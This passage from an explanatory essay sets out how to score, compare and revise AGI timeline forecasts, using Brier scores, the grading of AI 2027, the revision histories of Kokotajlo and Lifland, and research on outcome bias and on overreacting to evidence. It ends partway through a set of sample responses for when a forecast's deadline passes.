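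### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster often says "50 percent", but the events happen only 30 percent of the time. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 30 percent explanation by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. On average, one forecast adds

0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 1.4 ≈ 0.082

to the logarithm of the odds. Evidence of 20-to-1 strength requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it takes about 36 independent forecasts on average to expose the error. Even then luck matters. After 36 forecasts there is still about a 9 percent chance that the evidence favours the false claim of 50 percent.

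A larger error takes fewer forecasts to detect. If the true rate were 10 percent, about eight forecasts would be enough, but if it were 45 percent, about 600 would be needed.

If someone forecasts AGI by 2028 every month for three years, the 36 forecasts all succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent. Other predictions about AI by the same person can help in judging the forecaster's accuracy, provided the outcomes don't all depend on a single cause.

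### Before the event happens

A forecast that covers several dates can be partly scored once the first date passes. The invented forecast in the previous section gave minimal AGI a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2028, 65 percent by 2030, 80 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2050. Suppose minimal AGI arrives in mid-2029. The five Brier scores are then 0.04, 0.25, 0.1225, 0.04 and 0.01, which average about 0.09. Across the same deadlines, someone who had been certain of 2028 would average 0.2, and someone certain of 2040 would average 0.4. Extending the method to every possible deadline gives the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a date that is ten years out more than a date that is one year out, as it should.

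At the end of 2028, though, only the first two deadlines would have passed. The person certain of 2040 would have a perfect score, the invented forecast would average 0.145, and the person certain of 2028 would average 0.5. Until AGI arrives, forecasters who gave later dates will score better as deadlines pass, and someone who says "never" will have the best possible score. Anyone reporting an interim score should therefore state how much of each forecaster's curve covers deadlines that have already passed.

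The three authors of the August update from Lifland and colleagues make a good example, because each published a distribution for the arrival of an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
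| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that no Automated Coder would exist by the end of November 2027. Drawing a straight line between Lifland's first two dates suggests that he gave it about 84 percent, so that outcome would favour Lifland by only 1.7 to 1. If there were still none at the end of April 2030, the ratio would grow to about 5 to 1, because Kokotajlo gave that a 10 percent chance and Lifland gave it nearly 50. If an Automated Coder did arrive by November 2027, that would favour Kokotajlo by about 3 to 1. All three authors have since revised their views, but the revisions don't change the scores of their August forecasts.

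Forecasts with nearer deadlines can be scored sooner. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates for human-level AI are among the earliest, gave a less than 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If METR's later estimate is right, he underestimated the speed-up, and his forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

The best interim questions are relevant to AGI, and the rival forecasters expect different answers to them. Another benchmark record would do little to show whether Erdil or Lifland is right, because they may disagree mainly about what such scores mean. Asking what share of a random sample of office jobs AI can do unaided would be much more useful.

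### The grading of AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) is the most detailed interim grading of an AGI scenario. It compares the first nine months of *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote, with reality. It gives each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, while OpenAI's real valuation was at that level in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the real pace was about a third of the scenario's.

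Overall, the quantitative measures progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The authors raised this to about 75 percent in a note added in July, and by August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that agents that use a computer on people's behalf would struggle to attract regular users.

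The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

The grade matters because the authors use it to estimate dates. In the scenario, full coding automation comes 21 months after the start in April 2025, and superintelligence comes 33 months after it. Dividing 21 and 33 by the pace gives new dates:

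| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The first row matches the range that Lifland and Kokotajlo give, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

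Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported instead that the authors had pushed the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. That range probably comes from their median dates for full coding automation, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. If so, Observer reported dates for coding automation as dates for AGI.

#### Weaknesses of the grade

The authors graded their own work, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent, and taking the median of those predictions gave 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the category method is better. It stops a category with many similar predictions from dominating the result, but critics and admirers could each find a defensible number that suits their view.

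Two measures had unreliable starting points. AI Futures Project published an incorrect graph of METR's time horizon. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run from the model it was meant to show. AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was helping software engineers in early 2025. METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, came out after the scenario did. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Real progress during the year therefore looked close to zero, which arguably makes the grade too harsh.

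An independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put real events about one month behind the scenario. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is about 83 percent of the predicted pace. The check covered only the first few months, which its author acknowledges were the easiest to verify.

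A pace also doesn't directly measure calibration, because the scenario attached no probabilities to its events. But it can be roughly compared with the authors' medians in April 2025. If AGI comes at the end of 2027 in the story, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied a pace of about 85 percent, and Lifland's of 2031 implied about 44 percent (taking the middle of each year). The first grade of 65 percent was about halfway between these two paces, and the latest grade is much closer to Kokotajlo's.

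### Who underestimated AI progress

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts predicted slower progress. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months to happen.

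The table sets Todd's figures beside those from a survey about the end of 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. The survey's SWE-bench figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
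| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |
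| FrontierMath | 2025 survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 2025 survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2025 survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |

Todd was more optimistic than most panellists on the first two measures, so their errors were larger than his. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027. In early 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype.

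The 2025 survey helps test his claim that almost everybody was too slow. Its median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench. One-year forecasts seem to have been roughly right on average, and the large errors were mostly on maths and longer-range questions.

Older results from the Forecasting Research Institute are consistent with what Todd says about superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions that have resolved since its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the other participants did. The review covers about as many questions as the 36 forecasts needed to reveal a 20-point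 error, but the three language-model tests were hardly independent of one another.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. Being wrong by a factor of three matters much more for a prediction about several years than for one about six months. Multiplying Hassabis's October 2026 estimate of two to three years by anything from one to three gives a date between late 2028 and late 2035, and it is far from clear that a rule based on near-term predictions still works over such a long period.

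Sceptics also keep records. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. That is a good score if he marked himself fairly. However, predictions that something dramatic won't happen within a year are usually right, even when the event is only a few years away. Todd notes that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", though it anticipated AI's advances in mathematics. A fair comparison would need probabilities from Marcus and his opponents on the same questions.

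### Whether faster benchmarks mean earlier AGI

People who underestimated AI on benchmarks may also have set their AGI dates too late, but the evidence for this is weaker than the number of benchmark misses suggests.

Suppose an observer gives AGI a 20 percent chance by the end of 2028. They think a large benchmark surprise had a 90 percent chance if AGI is that close and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the surprise raises their estimate to 27 percent. Six such surprises would raise it to 74 percent only if they were independent, which would make the combined ratio 1.5⁶, or about 11. They are far from independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so he was too low on several measures at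 once. The observer's estimate should probably be much nearer to 27 percent than to 74.

Benchmarks also differ from the milestone, since an AI can go from 32 to 94 percent on hard mathematics problems without getting any better at running a shop's accounts for a month. Todd and most of the other forecasters were right about GDP and employment, which are closer to everyday work. They expected no large effects by now, and there have been none. That supports late dates for AGI if it is defined by whole occupations, as the LEAP panel does, though it is weaker evidence about a system that a laboratory has built but hardly anyone uses yet.

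The mathematics results are harder to dismiss because they bear on one of Todd's reasons for his 7 percent. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. If the new proofs hold up, the gap was smaller than he thought, which removes one reason to expect a long wait. The proofs would then be better evidence than another high score on a test of known problems.

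Todd's results and the grading of *AI 2027* together suggest that progress has been faster than superforecasters expected but slower than in the scenario. A forecaster who put AGI in 2050 because they expected benchmarks to rise slowly should move the date a good deal earlier, but one who doubted that benchmarks measure the right thing has less reason to change their forecast.

### Ledgers that count hits and misses

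Several websites list predictions about AI and mark each one right or wrong. This works for "a computer will pass this test by 2029", but not for a probability distribution, which doesn't give a single date.

AGIRecord's entry *Shane Legg* scores a 2011 forecast wrongly. It lists the "predicted arrival" as 2018 and counts the forecast as incorrect because Legg had thought that year plausible and it passed without human-level AI. But the entry also quotes him as giving a modal estimate of about 2025, "with a distribution that puts significant mass on the years around 2018".

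The quotation doesn't appear in the emailed questionnaire that AGIRecord cites, where Legg answered the question about dates by listing three years and nothing else. It isn't in his blog posts of 2009 and 2011 either. The quotation's opening, about human-level AI being passed in the mid-2020s, closely resembles a line in Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*. AGIRecord seems to have combined that line with a paraphrase of his other forecasts and put quotation marks around the result.

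Even if the quotation were real, the verdict would be wrong. Legg gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, so he gave what happened a 90 percent chance, and his Brier score for that deadline is 0.01. TIME accurately describes the same questionnaire as giving a 50 percent chance by 2028, a deadline that is still open. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) also includes Legg, but warns that his forecast was explicitly probabilistic and that the entry grades only the lower tail. Marking forecasts this way fails anyone who admits that AGI could come early, so forecasters can pass only by claiming more certainty than they have.

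In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of human-level AI to a single "median AI" date. This made the predictions comparable but hid how sure each person was. They advised extracting a checkable claim from a prediction without making the original weaker or stronger. AGIRecord made a prediction much stronger when it turned "10 percent by 2018" into "2018".

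AI Forecast Ledger is more careful and links each verdict to dated evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as a hit. That record is hard to interpret without probabilities. If the forecasters had given each event a 20 percent chance, one hit in five would be the expected result. If they had given each an 80 percent chance, the probability of one hit or none would be less than 1 percent, assuming the events were independent. The one hit, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from a bet between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky could have taken that bet without thinking the medal likely, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did.

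The site also collects "the loudest public predictions", and those with the shortest deadlines are judged first, so its early results probably make forecasters look worse than they are. Scoring predictions only as hits or misses also leaves out how late the misses came true. One of the four misses is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. If that is accurate, the prediction came true at most slightly late for Anthropic, though it could come true years late for the software industry as a whole.

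An annual review of the industry by the investor Nathan Benaich has a longer record. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits (48 percent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the forecasters grade themselves, and some of the grading was generous. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this as a hit even though the model they cited missed both targets. It scored 89.53 percent against 90.88 and had about a fifth of the parameters.

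The review's latest set, published on 8 October 2026, contains nine forecasts. Eight describe something that could happen, such as Visa or Mastercard deciding who pays when an AI agent makes a disputed purchase. The ninth says only "AGI 2027", with no definition, probability or conditions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a post on a Korean blog, contrasts this with the LEAP panel, which defined AGI before asking for a date. Lee also points out that the review now promises to mark a forecast with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check.

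The 48 percent hit rate isn't an estimate of the chance of AGI in 2027, either, since most of the earlier forecasts were about ordinary events such as company takeovers and new laws. The deadline is also uncertain, because if the next edition comes out in early October, as this one did, Benaich will have to grade "AGI 2027" with almost three months of the year left.

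## Revising a forecast and responding when it is judged right or wrong

Most forecasters change their AGI dates several times before any deadline arrives. Readers usually see only the latest date, so they can't tell whether new evidence, a new definition or new colleagues changed it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published their past dates and many of their reasons, and they admit they have forgotten some of the other reasons.

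### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median back to 2018. The last two rows of the table come from the group's April and November 2026 updates.

| When | Median | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Human–machine intelligence parity | None (inferred from a 30% chance by 2040) |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | High-level machine intelligence | None (inferred from a 40% chance by 2040) |
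| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Not defined | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not defined | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | None, but he had just discussed timelines with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
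| November 2025 | Around 2030 | AGI | Events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | None, but the group had just released a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 (calculated) | TED-AI | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | SAR | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

There is no recorded reason for the 20-year jump during 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, which may have influenced him, but the event he was forecasting also changed. People could lose the power to change the outcome before AI matches them at everything, so part of the jump may come from the new definition.

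The event being forecast changed again in November 2026, so comparing "SAR in 2027" with "AGI in December 2030" overstates how far Kokotajlo's date moved. The two dates are three years or more apart partly because automated research should come before AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. His date for SAR moved by only one or two years, since in August he had given it a 50 percent chance before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues.

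Kokotajlo and colleagues explained their April revision best. It moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR improved its measurements and tested new models, he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at a steady four months each. Roughly a third of the 18-month revision therefore came from his opinion about the threshold.

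### Lifland's dates, and the reasons he forgot

Lifland's median forecast was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why he made those two changes, but he thinks the second came partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They may well have been the kind of people whose bias he had tried to correct for in 2021.

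In December 2024 he changed his forecast to 2032 because of early versions of the group's model and better results than he had expected on a test of AI research skills. By April 2025 his forecast was 2031. In July he pushed it back to 2033, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he pushed it back again, to 2035, because of intermediate results from the next model.

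If Lifland can't remember exactly why he moved his date from 2050 to 2038, neither he nor anyone else can check whether the reason still holds. A sentence of explanation saved with each new date would have made that check possible.

He did record how his January 2026 forecast differed from the model's output, so readers who disagree with either adjustment can undo it. He put an Automated Coder about 18 months later than the model's output. He put TED-AI about 18 months earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

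### The speed-up the model missed

AI Futures Project released that model in December 2025. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than that of the group's previous model, in significant part because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

For a while the evidence seemed to support this change. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier and said that better methods and more evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the group's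 model.

One such surprise doesn't prove a model wrong, but it should reduce trust in the model if there is a plausible alternative. Suppose the authors had been 80 percent sure of their model and had given the other 20 percent to a rival that put the chance of such a speed-up at 40 percent. Their trust in their own model should then fall to

(0.8 × 4%) / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%) ≈ 29%.

The fall should be smaller if METR may have overestimated the speed-up, because the model would then have done better than it seems.

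The authors looked for the fault in both the model's settings and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. That was an honest answer five days after METR's report, but one of their new dates, February 2027 for SAR, comes from the same model after they discarded the runs that didn't fit METR's estimate. If the model's structure is wrong, choosing among its runs won't correct it. The simpler extrapolations they published alongside it are less exposed to this problem.

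Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, is an older forecast that has been reviewed more fully. It estimated how much computation training an AGI would take and when developers would have that much, and its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that growing computing power would drive progress, and says her guesses about how much AGI needs are still reasonable. It then asks which of the other inputs made the date about 20 years too late, drawing on a report card that compared a later version of the model with data from 2020 to 2025. Reviewers could do this because Cotra had published her inputs separately. However, they judged her date against newer forecasts, because there is still no agreed date for AGI's arrival.

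### How much a forecast should move

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something, but they shouldn't be able to predict which way the revisions will go on average. If someone at 50 percent expects next month's evidence to leave them at 60, they already have reason to say 60.

They can still think a rise more likely than a fall, as long as the fall would be larger. Suppose a forecaster at 50 percent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a coming report will raise their estimate to 55. They must then expect it to fall to 30 otherwise, because

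0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%.

With a fixed deadline, the usual pattern is the reverse, with many small falls and an occasional large rise.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test of whether someone changes their mind too much. Square each change in the forecast, and add the squares until the outcome is known. For someone who updates correctly from an initial probability p, the expected total is

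p × (1 − p).

Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the second toss takes it to 100 or 0. The squared changes add up to 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16, whichever way the second toss lands. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and the total is 0.25², or 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

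For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. A move from 50 to 65 percent, as in Legg's case, adds 0.0225. If the event then happens, the last step, from 65 to 100 percent, adds 0.1225, for a total of 0.145. If it doesn't, the last step, from 65 percent to 0, adds 0.4225, for a total of 0.445. Weighting these totals by 65 and 35 percent gives 0.25 again.

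Since 0.25 is an average, someone who updates correctly can easily exceed it on a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50 percent and updates correctly has no more than a 5 percent chance of a total above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who moved from 30 to 70 percent or back again each month would pass 2.07 in a little over a year. There is no such cutoff for too little movement in a single forecast, because someone whose forecast hardly moves may have received little news.

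The test needs probabilities for a fixed event and deadline, so it doesn't work on a series of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was, some pattern of evidence could justify any series of expected values, however wildly it swings. The move from 2070 to 2027 and back to 2030 therefore can't show by itself that Kokotajlo overreacted.

His chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is more useful. It was somewhere under 50 percent in April 2025 and about 20 percent in January 2026. The group's November range for TED-AI before 2028 was 35 to 65 percent. If we take 45, 20 and 50 percent as his three forecasts, the squared changes are 0.0625 and 0.09, which total about 0.15. At 50 percent he should expect another 0.25 before the outcome is known, for a total of about 0.40. The expected total from a start of 45 percent was 0.25, so he is on course for about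 60 percent more movement than expected. His total is still far below the cutoffs, so these forecasts are compatible with sensible updating.

Many forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than correct updating would produce on average. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Someone who forecasts AI could get some idea of whether they do this by calculating the same totals for their forecasts on questions that have already resolved.

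### Whether the November revisions came too late

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their pace. By the logic of Augenblick and Rabin's test, anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' claims should already have allowed for that in their forecast, so the report should have changed it very little.

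Kokotajlo can answer that the report surprised him, whether or not it should have. In April his group noted that some company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than the group did, but gave this only modest weight because many other researchers expected it later. That was reasonable when outsiders couldn't check the claims. METR had seen private data and had no product to sell, so its report was better evidence than another statement from the companies.

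Lifland's history supports Mowshowitz more. All five of his recorded changes between 2021 and April 2025 moved his date earlier. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely each time, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16. The run suggests that he moved his date too little each time. This is weak evidence, because five changes is a short record and AI progress may really have been faster than expected five times in a row.

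Forecasters can also make both mistakes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with the same habit would change their date after every model release, then change it too little when a rare, informative report appeared. Mowshowitz himself worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events.

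Setting revision dates in advance helps with both problems. Kokotajlo's group tentatively planned quarterly updates, which would let small developments accumulate between revisions and still allow an extra update when something large happens, as happened in November.

### How people judge a single result

People who treat 50 percent as a dividing line also misjudge results. In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner call this the "wrong side of maybe" mistake. Such people will say that Legg's 65 percent was wrong if minimal AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, and right if it does. They would judge a forecast of 51 percent the same way as one of 99 percent.

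This habit rewards vague language. Tetlock said in Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that forecasters who gave Hillary Clinton a numerical chance just before the 2016 election risked much more embarrassment than someone who called her victory "a distinct possibility", a phrase vague enough to look right whatever happened.

A related mistake is outcome bias, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a doctor chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students read two versions of this case, placed far apart in the questionnaire.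 Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor had the same information in both versions.

Over all the paired cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs and the failed version higher in 9 percent. They rated both versions the same in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Some participants in the research said that outcomes shouldn't count, but let them count anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people online, using separate groups for the good and bad outcomes so that nobody could copy an earlier answer, and also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

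In the heart operation example, the students knew that the risk of death was 8 percent, so they could learn nothing from a death about whether the doctor had the odds right. But nobody knows the true chance of AGI by 2028, so the outcome is evidence about the forecaster's estimate, although it is a mistake to give one result too much weight.

Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely others would have thought that outcome beforehand. If AGI arrives in 2028, many people will probably remember it as having been obvious in 2026. Anyone who wants credit for having predicted or doubted it will need a dated statement.

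### Excuses and explanations

Forecasters also judge their own results too generously. Tetlock studied how experts on politics reacted when events proved them wrong, and CXO Advisory summarises three of the defences he catalogued: the timing was off, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck. His book *Expert Political Judgment* describes several more, including blaming an outside shock and claiming to have made "the right mistake". After 2028 they might sound like this:

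| Defence | AGI version | What would make it a fair explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, just later than I said" | The original forecast gave a stated probability to those later dates |
| Almost right | "One laboratory was a single training run away" | The forecaster had said beforehand how to recognise a near miss, and the evidence meets that description |
| Bad luck | "I only said 50 percent" | The forecaster did say 50 percent, and about half of their other 50 percent forecasts came true |
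| An outside shock | "The chip shortage spoiled it" | The forecast was explicitly conditional on there being no such shortage |
| The right mistake | "It was better to warn people too early" | The forecaster had published the warning and the probability separately |

A forecaster's defence can be true and still be an excuse. To tell whether it is one, it helps to ask whether the forecaster wrote it down before the result and whether they would have accepted it from an opponent.

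Legg's joking defence that he had said only 50 percent is fair for two reasons. The number is on record, and he could hardly object if a sceptic who had given AGI a 40 percent chance by the same date used the same defence after it arrived. The defence would be less convincing if he had made ten unrelated 50 percent forecasts and all ten had failed, because a calibrated forecaster has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of that.

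"Only the timing was off" does not work as a defence of a forecast that was only about timing. Suppose a sceptic says that AGI won't come before 2050 and it arrives in 2033. Most people who had expected it in 2028 would reject the claim that the sceptic was basically right apart from the timing, so they should not use the same defence if AGI arrives in 2045.

A forecaster who uses the "almost right" defence to claim partial credit for a narrow miss also has to accept less than full credit for a forecast that only just came true. For example, if a laboratory finishes an AGI on 28 December 2028, a forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 is correct, but a four-day delay would have made it wrong.

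#### Three public responses

In a review of his own AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd identifies two mistakes. He gave too little weight to the fast trend since 2024, and he misread benchmark scores. Todd explains that when performance improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. He had treated the rise from 2 to 4 as more like a rise from 10 to 12. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Although he hadn't recorded either explanation beforehand, he uses them to identify what he would do differently, not to argue that he was right, and his later forecasts test whether the changes worked.

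Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but added that it might take ten. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

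His admission that he spoke too broadly is useful, and he had publicly allowed for ten years. It is harder to accept that the forecast covered only images, because his advice was about whether to train people for the whole job. Timing was also central to that advice. A medical student in 2016 had to decide whether radiologists would have enough work over the following decades, and a forecast that was right only about the direction of change wouldn't have answered that.

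Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That October he said this was now true at Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. His prediction wasn't limited to those companies, so this defence narrows it after the deadline. He would probably not accept the same defence from a sceptic who had predicted that programmers would ignore AI and later pointed to a few companies where they did.

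Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, which suggests that a prediction like Amodei's, judged more fairly, can be late and still have some value. His prediction would have been much easier to judge if Amodei had said whose code he meant and how to count it. Redwood Research has tried to reword another Anthropic prediction, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, so that events can prove it true or false. Anthropic still has a few weeks to say whether it accepts that wording.

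### What to say when the deadline passes

A forecaster should publish a response in the same place as the original forecast and just as prominently. It should start with the original wording, because a paraphrase written after the result will tend to favour the writer. The judges' ruling and the score should come next. The forecaster should explain what they learned and give a new forecast only after that.

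The sample statements below respond to the invented forecast of 4 December 2026 from the section on presenting a forecast. That forecast gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and a 42 percent chance overall. If a deliberate slowdown did happen, the response should say so and score only the 42 percent forecast.

#### If it has arrived

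Suppose the judges rule in September 2029 that a system finished before the deadline has passed the test.

> On 4 December 2026 I gave a 50 percent chance that "a developer will first finish a single AI system that can do the cognitive tasks most adults typically do, at least as well as the median adult" by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028, if there was no deliberate slowdown. There was no slowdown, and the judges have ruled that a system finished in November 2028 passed. My Brier score is 0.25 and would have been the same if the system had failed. My overall forecast of 42 percent scores 0.34. This result doesn't show that my method works. I wrongly expected long, untidy tasks to hold AI back for longer. I now give a 50 percent chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will also match exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories, by the end of 2031.

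The sentence about the method matters, even if it is tempting to leave out, because hundreds of people have named dates for AGI and some of them will be right whenever it arrives. According to a forecasting class that Edge (2015) published, superforecasters are alert to this kind of luck and remember that somebody is bound to win a contest with enough entrants.

#### If it hasn't arrived

Suppose that by mid-January 2029 every leading developer has told the judges that it has nothing to submit, and the judges rule that the answer is no.

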